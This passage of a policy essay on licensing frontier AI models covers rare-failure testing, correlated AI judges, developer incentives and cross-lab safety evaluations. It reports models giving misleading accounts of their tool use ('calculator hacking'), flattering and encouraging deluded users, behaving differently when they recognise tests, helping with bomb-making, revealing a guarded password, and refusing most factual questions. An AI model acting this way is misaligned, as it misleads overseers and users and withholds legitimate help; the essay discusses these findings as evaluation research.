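Critics such as the Center for American Progress seem right that companies now need the administration's consent in practice. But this falls short of approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, which depends on tests the firm knows it has to pass. With GPT-5.6, outsiders saw something close to a veto but could not see which results it was based on.

The finished framework did not make this clearer. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had read it or when companies would start using it. In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. By then the big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret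 AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The framework was still unpublished in October.

CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or confirm that one took place. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

A licensing authority has reason to keep its test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass a published hacking test and attackers might learn from it. That does not justify hiding the procedure or the standard for passing. If those are secret, small developers can't prepare for them, and outside researchers can't point out dangers that the tests leave out. The FAA publishes its requirements for aircraft, and *Certified Safe* would let its authority keep some experiments private while inviting public comment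 on the risks its requirements should cover.

### China's compulsory assessment

China has had a compulsory system since August 2023. A company that offers generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, set numerical pass marks. A model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions, and refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should refuse. The standard put political content first among the risks.

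The administration publishes the names of the several hundred services it has registered, which is good evidence that a state can put a large number of models through a compulsory test. The list provides little evidence of how well the test detects dangers, because it does not show what the assessors found in the models that passed or in those that failed. The pass marks also suit some dangers much better than others. A model that answers one forbidden question in twenty may be tolerable if the worst result is an offensive remark, but the same rate would be far too high for instructions to make a nerve agent.

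### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

An AI model is harder to regulate than a drug in one respect: a drug's molecule is the same for every patient, while a model can change. Customers can train it further on their own data, or build software around it that lets it carry out long tasks, and either change can create new risks. Carpenter and Ezell ask when the altered model becomes a new product that needs its own approval. The company that alters the model may not be the one that built it, and may have less money for testing and less knowledge of how the model works.

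*Certified Safe* proposes licensing the underlying model, limiting its uses through the deployment card and repeating a sample of the tests after significant changes. This could work for a model that stays on the developer's computers, but it is much less useful for an open-weight model, which anyone can alter without telling the authority.

Deciding which models to examine is also getting harder. The best model of 2021, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). By late 2023, a model with only 7 billion did better on a standard test of knowledge. A threshold based on computing power will therefore miss a growing number of capable models unless the authority keeps lowering it, which would bring in more applicants. *Certified Safe* would allow exceptions to the threshold for unusual designs below it and calls for research into better filters, but it describes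 this as one of the deepest problems with its scheme.

Drug regulators also know roughly what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, so there are established ways to measure the damage and estimate how likely it is. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. They suspect that with AI, nobody can even complete the list. They think the greatest obstacle to approval regulation may be that AI evaluation lacks the large samples and well-defined risks of drug testing. *Certified Safe* largely agrees, and gives its worst rating both to writing a complete set of requirements and to finding experiments that prove a model meets them.

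The AI Now Institute concludes that the FDA's approach suits specific applications better than general-purpose models. A tool that reads chest scans performs one task, and its makers can count its mistakes. For general-purpose models, the institute would require at least clear documentation, and it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle systemic risk.

Some dangers, however, come from the general-purpose model itself, even if nobody builds an application on it. An authority doesn't always need to estimate a probability for these. For example, it can test whether a model can give working help with a nerve agent without estimating how many people will ask for it. Approval regulation should therefore work best when the authority tests for a short list of grave, well-specified dangers, and worst when it has to vouch for a model's safety in general.

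Even for specified dangers, the testing methods are often immature. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods checked, for example, whether an agent had booked the right flight, but they could miss a serious mistake it made along the way, which shows up only when somebody reads every step.

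The last main difficulty Carpenter and Ezell raise is that the risk can spread across borders. A dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, so a country can protect its patients by keeping it off the market. A model that one country refuses to license may still do harm there if a thief copies it or a developer abroad builds something similar under looser rules. Licensing in one country therefore needs some agreement with others. Drug rules offer a precedent for standards rising in such a situation. Europe's were long weaker than those of the United States, but Europe moved towards the American standards instead of undercutting them, and many observers now consider its rules stricter. Training a frontier model also takes so much computing power that the owners of large data centres could help authorities notice an undeclared project.

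### Staff, time and repeated tests

Tests of this kind need many skilled people. Carpenter and Ezell point out that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. For large banks, regulators watch hundreds or even thousands of indicators every quarter.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each employee cost $200,000, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. According to the Associated Press, the centre's director was dismissed within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has run it since. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders cannot tell how many serious failures its dozens of evaluations have found.

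By November the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear politicians will soften its findings to please the industry. Others think the White House connection could bring it more prominence and money. Companies can also gain influence over a regulator by funding it. The FDA charges drug makers fees to pay for its reviews, and the AI Now Institute warns that the agency has to account to those companies for its budget.

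Time is just as scarce. FDA reviewers have 6 to 10 months to decide on a new drug after the trials are over. A review of that length that began when GPT-5.6 first appeared in June 2026 would end between late December and the following April. OpenAI had submitted Astra for review by early September, before even the shorter review would have ended. *Certified Safe* proposes doing most of the work in parallel. The authority would write its requirements while the model is training, and the developer would submit each result as soon as it was ready, leaving only a final check. This would save a lot of time, but the authority would need enough staff to follow several developers at once.

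The authority would also need to retest models after approving them, because a model can become more dangerous after release even if it hasn't changed. For example, somebody may publish a better way to combine it with other software. Robert Califf, a former commissioner of the FDA, has warned that AI models in medicine need repeated evaluation, and that the effort could exceed what any existing regulatory scheme can manage. The burden would probably be even heavier for a general-purpose model, which has many more uses to check.

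*Certified Safe* proposes licensing only the few most capable models and repeating only a sample of the tests, to keep the work manageable. That seems workable for a handful of grave dangers, but the authority could not also test the model for every hospital and bank that uses it in its own way.

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these difficulties rule licensing out. They point out that the FDA acquired its present powers and methods gradually. The 1906 law let the government inspect and remove drugs only after they were on sale. In the 1930s it gained the power to review new drugs before sale, and in 1962, after advances in pharmacology and statistics had made good trials possible, it began to require proof that they worked. Lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting, could likewise help officials learn what to measure before they gain the power to block a model. *Certified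 Safe* similarly suggests that its requirements could start as broad principles and become exact rules as regulators gain experience.

This convincingly answers the objection that nobody yet knows how to test a frontier model properly. But drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and some of its biggest reforms came in response to disasters. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning by experience may be the wrong approach to the most severe AI risks, because a country might not recover from the failure it needed to learn from.

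## How many trials it takes to find a rare failure

Customers put a model through far more trials than any licensing authority can. How much this matters depends mainly on how rare the failure is.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails in some particular way in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore:

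1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 conversations. Once the public has 100 million conversations a day with the model, the same failure happens about 100 times daily. The table gives the chance of at least one occurrence for other rates.

| How often the failure occurs | 10,000 conversations | 1 million | 100 million |
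|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Once in 100,000 | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Once in 1 million | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Once in 10 million | 0.1% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| Once in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

If n trials produce no failures, testers can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate, p. They find the value of p at which there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures, by setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small. By this *rule of three*, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

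After 10,000 clean conversations, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 failures a day at the volume above. To bring the limit down to one in a million, an authority would need three million clean conversations, and a person or a program would have to check every one. No practical number of clean trials is enough for a failure that must not happen even once.

Both formulas assume that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. An authority that tests a model with ten thousand rewordings of a question about pathogens learns almost nothing about the model's tax advice.

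At 100 million conversations a day, the public has three million in about 43 minutes, so a one-in-a-million failure will very probably happen within an hour of a wide release. But somebody still has to recognise and report it. If users reported one in 1,000 of the failures they met (an invented figure), 100 failures a day would produce one report every ten days.

### What drug trials miss

Drug regulators have kept good records of safety problems found after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It tracks them until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years, and counts withdrawals over safety, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label) and public safety communications.

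Medical Xpress (2017) gives the totals as 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 communications. These affected 71 of the drugs, or 32 per cent. The median time from approval to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years.

Most of the main trials behind such approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less. If none of 1,000 patients has a certain reaction, it could still affect one patient in 333. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000 patients, but it will occur in about 100 of the first million people who take the drug. A six-month trial also cannot reveal a harm that takes two years to develop, however many patients it includes.

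CBS News' *Drug safety issues often arise after FDA approval, new study finds* reports the researchers' caution that the result doesn't necessarily mean the FDA approves drugs too soon. Only 3 of the 222 drugs left the market over safety, so few were clear false approvals. In most cases the agency learned something that changed the advice on a drug that stayed on sale. The study counts only problems the agency acted on, so it can't show how many remain undiscovered.

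A newer paper, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, reports that 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs (69 per cent) approved through this faster route from 2011 to 2020 had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This figure is not comparable with the 32 per cent from Downing and colleagues because it includes ordinary additions to the warnings on a label, which 33 of the drugs received and which Downing and colleagues did not count.

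The drug record is good evidence that careful trials before sale miss harms that wide use later reveals, but its percentages don't apply to AI. A drug trial needs a volunteer for every observation, while an AI developer can run a million test conversations without endangering anyone. But some users try to make AI models more dangerous, which patients don't do with their medicine, and few chatbot users watch for harms the way doctors watch for side effects. AI models are also replaced much sooner than drugs. OpenAI went through four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026, so a fault that took 4.2 years to surface would appear only after the model had been replaced.

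### Asking the same question again

A model's answers are partly random, so the same question can get a refusal on one try and a dangerous answer on another. A test that asks each question once will miss many of these cases.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when they took one answer per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when they took 10,000 answers per request. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6 per cent on a single answer but reached 64 per cent over 10,000, a difference between the two models that did not show up in the single-answer test.

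Some of these findings may be false alarms, because another AI model judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 per cent of requests if each request had 10,000 answers. But the actual judge found harmful answers to only 18 per cent of the requests given to a third model, Olmo-3-7B. Unless it was much less reliable on Llama's answers, false alarms can explain only a small part of the 74 per cent.

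The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had each request reworded 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19 per cent with the worst rewording. A tester who used only the original wording would have thought the model was safe.

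The gap between one try and many also appears in tasks that most people find easy. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, and with four tries they could solve at least one variant in every family. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8 per cent. Nearly three quarters of all the models' wrong answers involved visual perception.

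Rare failures matter most when a model has to complete many steps in a row. If it gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time.

The exam's scores do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. Their choice of subjects is more relevant to the case for market testing. They began with widely shared social media posts showing elementary mistakes by newly released models, so users had found these kinds of failure before a developer turned them into a systematic test.

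### Looking in the right place

A red team can search for a rare failure instead of waiting for it to turn up by chance. Suppose its members know which subjects are dangerous and which tricks tend to defeat safeguards, and that this knowledge makes the one-in-a-million failure a thousand times more likely in each trial. In 10,000 trials they can expect to see it about ten times, and the chance of missing it is about one in 22,000.

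As a rough rule, n trials that each make a failure k times more likely are equivalent to k × n ordinary conversations, which here comes to ten million. The public holds that many conversations in under two and a half hours. But at the invented reporting rate above, users would take 100 days to send in ten reports, while the red team could have ten of its own before release. A small team can therefore outdo a very large public if it knows what to look for and recognises the failure.

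If the team looks in the wrong place, k can be close to zero, and extra trials hardly help. The market's volume therefore still gives it an advantage in finding failures that nobody had thought to look for, such as the merged repair requests.

Directed search may also produce examples of failures too rare ever to occur in practice, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. An authority that treated every such example as grounds for refusal would make many false rejections, so it also needs to know how common the failure is.

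*Importance sampling* estimates how often a rare failure occurs by sampling where the failure is common, then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common. They then collect answers from the altered model and divide the count for each harmful one by how many times less likely the original model was to write it. As a simplified example, suppose 250 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original was 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original's failure rate is then half of one in 5,000, or one in 10,000. Asking the original model 500 times would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of showing the failure.

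In experiments by Angell and colleagues, this method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as plain repetition. It requires access to the model's weights, which an authority could demand. So far they have tried it only on small models and single questions, not on agents that carry out long tasks.

The correction also works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered model seldom produces some of the original's more likely failures, the estimate can become very unstable or collapse, even though testers see many harmful answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem to be leading to the failure.

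### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, asked whether a test too small to show a failure could still be used to predict one. They gave each question its own *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. For n questions with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the earlier formula without the assumption that every trial is equally risky.

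A few questions usually account for much of the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore take the ten highest failure probabilities in a small test and plot them, on a suitable logarithmic scale, against the number of questions one would have to ask to find one as bad. Extreme value theory suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line. Jones and colleagues extend this line to estimate how likely a failure is on the worst question in a set many times larger.

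They tried this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Their predictions of how dangerous the worst question would be were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the questions.

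A forecast that is accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough for a developer to see that a problem needs attention, but that is a wide margin if a licence depends on staying below a fixed rate. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one sentence of instructions, although a model can give the same help in many wordings. The forecasts also depend on later questions resembling the test questions, which they won't if attackers change their approach as they learn.

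Newer work has dealt with some of this. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of any answer the judge considers harmful, rather than the chance of one particular sentence. They used 30 per cent of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the rest. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) samples the model's internal activity, because text is hard to vary in small steps. Even so, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

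All these methods need testers to specify the failure beforehand. OpenAI has tried to avoid this by using records of real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took people's conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then looked for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looked for new ones. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

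The predicted rates followed the real ones closely across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half from one model to the next, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, the replays were about as accurate overall as assuming that the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

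The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, which they think they can fix. The audit would have caught this behavior before it first appeared in GPT-5.1, although nobody had been looking for it.

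The replays can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour in their audit only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could therefore rule out only new kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000. Misbehaviour just below that rate would happen nearly 2,900 times in 100 million conversations. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to show up in a million replays.

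Replaying past chats gives a pre-release test some of the market's breadth, but those chats come from people using the last model, so the test will miss uses that only the new one makes possible. The forecasts were also less accurate with public data. They were off by a factor of about 2.4 on average with a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. So an authority could learn something without developers' records, but it would do better if it could demand them.

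Test results are a less reliable guide to how often a model will fail in real use if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The rate for replays was close to the rate for real conversations, which is a strong argument for using replays.

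### What more evaluators add

Suppose five evaluators examine a model, and each has a 40 per cent chance of finding a certain flaw. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, so together they have about a 92 per cent chance of finding it. If they all use the same method and make the same mistakes, their combined chance of finding it stays at 40 per cent.

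Evaluators increasingly use AI models to grade answers, as Angell, Williams and their colleagues did, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time (chance would produce a third). More accurate models had more errors in common, even when their companies and designs differed.

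Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in more recent models. They had models judge which of two answers was better and measured the correlation between the judges' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

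Hossain and colleagues convert such figures into an effective number of independent judges with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation. For the three frontier models, the result is about 1.4. Ten verdicts from smaller open-weight models, with a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent verdicts. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

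Suppose the five evaluators all run the same search in 56 per cent of cases and work independently in the rest. Any two of them would then have a correlation of 0.56, and all five together would find the flaw 63 per cent of the time. This is only an illustration, since comparing two answers is easier than searching a model for a hidden danger, and human experts may share fewer blind spots than AI models.

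Choosing evaluators from different companies didn't help much in Hossain and colleagues' tests, because frontier models from different developers shared about as many errors as those from one developer. Mixing strong and weak models helped more. Adding five smaller open-weight judges to six frontier ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But three frontier judges from different companies still gave slightly more accurate majority verdicts than the mixed panel, 93.3 per cent against 91.5, so adding more independent judges helps only if they are also good enough at the task.

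Different kinds of test can also share blind spots. Williams and colleagues list 27 cases in which both the replays and OpenAI's usual tests predicted whether some kind of forbidden content would become more or less common. The replays were wrong in 7 cases and the usual tests in 11. Both were wrong in 5, where about 3 would be expected if their errors were independent. 27 cases are too few to measure the overlap well, but the usual tests were right in only 2 of the 7 cases that the replays got wrong. An authority that hires a second evaluator should therefore ask what the second evaluator has found that the first one missed.

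## Who has reason to look for failures and report them

Adding evaluators helps only if they want to find failures. Searching takes money and skilled staff, and a person who finds a failure may have good reasons to keep quiet about it. Developers, their rivals, outside researchers and officials have different reasons for searching and for reporting or withholding what they find.

### A developer and its own flaws

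Suppose a developer could run one more search before release. The search costs c and has a probability q of finding a serious flaw. If the flaw stays hidden, it will eventually cost the developer L in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. If the developer finds it first, fixing it and delaying the release will cost D. A developer that thinks only about money will search if:

q(L − D) > c

Suppose the search costs $1 million and has a 10 per cent chance of success, L is $30 million and D is $25 million (all invented figures). The developer's expected gain is only $500,000, so it doesn't search. But if the flaw would do $200 million of harm in total, the search would have been worth $17.5 million to society.

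Real developers are more complex than this, and many of their staff want to prevent harm for its own sake. The law can also change developers' incentives, for example by raising L through heavier liability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to build advanced AI, concludes that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe releases even when the worst outcome is an existential catastrophe.

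D includes more than lost weeks. News of a flaw can frighten customers, and rivals can learn from a published explanation how to avoid the same mistake. A written record that the company knew of a danger also makes it harder to argue in court that no careful firm could have foreseen the harm. Even reporting rules can discourage a search. California's 15-day limit starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that investigates complaints less thoroughly has less to report. If an authority orders the search, the developer no longer decides whether to look, which is probably the best incentive argument for licensing.

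### Findings that everyone can use

Safety findings are also useful to people who did not pay for them. Suppose a study of a new kind of safeguard bypass would cost $3 million and save each of five developers $1 million. Together they would save $5 million, but no single developer has a reason to spend $3 million to save $1 million. Each would rather wait for another to do the work and publish it. Economists call this *free-riding*, and it leads an industry to produce too little of anything that all its members can use. If one developer pays for the study and keeps it secret, the others must repeat the work or go without the findings.

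Reporting a failure can help others a great deal, because developers build their models in similar ways. Mehta (2026) warns in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that a bypass found in one company's AI agent may work on similar agents elsewhere before any company's internal review can respond.

### Racing and the effort spent on safety

Economists disagree about whether adding competitors makes developers more careful or less. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe.

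In this model, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. A lone developer wins whenever it finishes, so it can take its time, but each extra rival makes a careful firm more likely to come second. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

If there are more than a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Extra resources always speed up the race. They can also make it safer when there are few firms, because each can then afford both speed and safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many.

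These results depend on an enormous reward for coming first, and on speed and safety competing for the same resources. Those conditions fit a race to AGI better than the sale of office software, where a firm that launches a month late loses a month of sales and buyers can punish a careless firm. The model also doesn't separate testing from other safety work. It gives a reason to expect less testing in a crowded race, but it doesn't estimate how much less.

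Mattias Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of firms. In the model in Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, restraint costs nothing except a weaker product, and the least careful player alone determines the risk of catastrophe. The players can stay at a given level of caution only if loosening their restrictions by 1 per cent would cut everyone's chance of survival by at least this many per cent:

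α(N − 1)π / (N(N + π))

Here N is the number of players, and α measures how much a stronger product improves the chance of winning. π is the value of winning to the most reckless player, on a scale where the loss from a catastrophe is 1. Players become more reckless as the result gets larger.

If α is 1 and π is 0.5, the result falls from 0.10 with two players to 0.04 with ten. With many competitors, a slightly stronger product is less likely to change who wins, so there is less to gain from cutting corners. Two players are therefore the worst case, but only if π is no more than 1. If the gain from winning is five times the loss from a catastrophe, the result rises from 0.36 with two players to 0.40 with five.

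A single developer is safest in both models, so neither supports the view that rivalry alone makes firms careful. The case for preferring two large developers to five is much weaker, because that result changes with the assumptions. But a single developer would leave customers with no alternative, and there would be no rival to examine its AI models.

### What developers know about each other

Publishing test results tells rivals how far ahead or behind they are, which may change how much they spend on safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states competing to build a dangerous technology. Each state's performance is its research capability minus what it spends on safety. If one state leads by d, its chance of winning is:

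1 / (1 + e^(−md))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of winning is about 52 per cent if m is 1 and over 99 per cent if m is 50.

When both states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually stronger, so public information makes the race safer unless leads are highly decisive. They expect leads to be more decisive when a technology is a new version of an existing one. Much of frontier AI seems to fit that description, so their result is not a clear argument for openness about capabilities.

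A newer model provides a clearer argument for openness. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Both race when the risk is low, but when it is high, the leader stops and waits for safety research to catch up, even without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

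Unlike the two firms in this model, real developers do not know how large the risk is. Convincing evidence that their models are more dangerous than they thought could therefore give them a selfish reason to slow down. This makes sharing evidence of danger more useful than sharing rankings of ability, although one test may reveal both.

### Testing a rival's models

When a company finds a flaw in a rival's product, any delay hurts the rival, and the company may win customers. It therefore has a reason to run searches that the rival would skip. Companies do examine each other's models, as Amazon did with Anthropic's Fable 5. But a company gains most from publicising flaws that its own model doesn't share. Leading models often make the same mistakes, so there are some failures that no company would gain an advantage by publicising.

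In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated by running their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some outer filters relaxed. Both published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side. An AI agent held thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models, and staff reviewed its findings.

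Overall, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse. When background instructions encouraged cooperation, they gave detailed help with things like improvised bombs and attacks on sporting events, often after a simple, direct request. Except for o3, every model from both companies showed some *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with the user. Some models eventually encouraged simulated users who seemed to have delusions.

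OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they did worse than o3 and o4-mini on safeguard-bypass tests. In one case, Opus 4 recognised an attempt to extract a password and reasoned that it should refuse, but then revealed the password. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. The OpenAI models declined less often but made up more answers.

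OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found broadly matched its existing research priorities, though it valued the unusual scenarios, such as tests of whether a model would report its owner's wrongdoing. This suggests that the tests mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew, although a company has some reason to describe a rival's findings this way. Anthropic's team thought that no single group could explore all the useful ways to design such tests.

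All the models were already on sale, so the exercise could not have prevented a bad release. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the companies were still negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models, with neither side keeping the other's data. Those tests would also come too late to prevent a bad release. To find failures before customers do, each company would have to show its unreleased models to its closest competitor.

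### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law may also discourage cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can stop companies from testing together or telling each other about accidents. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead proposes official guidance, or legislation based on existing rules for sharing information and for joint research.

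The legal risk varies with what the companies agree to do. Two developers who tell each other about a safeguard bypass are exchanging technical facts, but if they agree to hold back a model until both have fixed the bypass, they restrict what customers can buy, a classic antitrust concern. American regulators made a similar distinction in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement reassured companies about sharing technical details of threats and defences, but does not necessarily settle whether AI developers may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

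Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had sought a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a much narrower one, for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that they tried to add it to the annual defence bill.

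OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, agrees that the law already permits genuine safety work. A joint slowdown raises much harder questions, but detection only requires companies to share their findings, so antitrust law looks like a fairly small obstacle to detection. Clear guidance would probably remove most of the companies' fear of breaking the law.

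### Protection for outside researchers

Independent researchers have no launch to protect and no rival product to sell. They gain a reputation by publishing failures, but they risk losing their accounts or facing legal action if their tests break a developer's terms of use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for researchers. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow those rules. A shared system would pass each report to every developer the flaw may affect.

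This would help with free-riding, because a finding about one model would reach every company that might have the same flaw. It would not pay for the search, though developers could offer rewards, as software companies do for reports of security holes. A safe harbour also would not give researchers access to unreleased models.

Mehta proposes a central government clearinghouse for findings about the models that developers use internally. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would still do the searching and would report what they found to the clearinghouse, which would alert specialist groups responsible for organising a response. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot because neither of the American agencies Mehta suggests for the work has the power to require such reports.

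### Two disputes over what outsiders may learn

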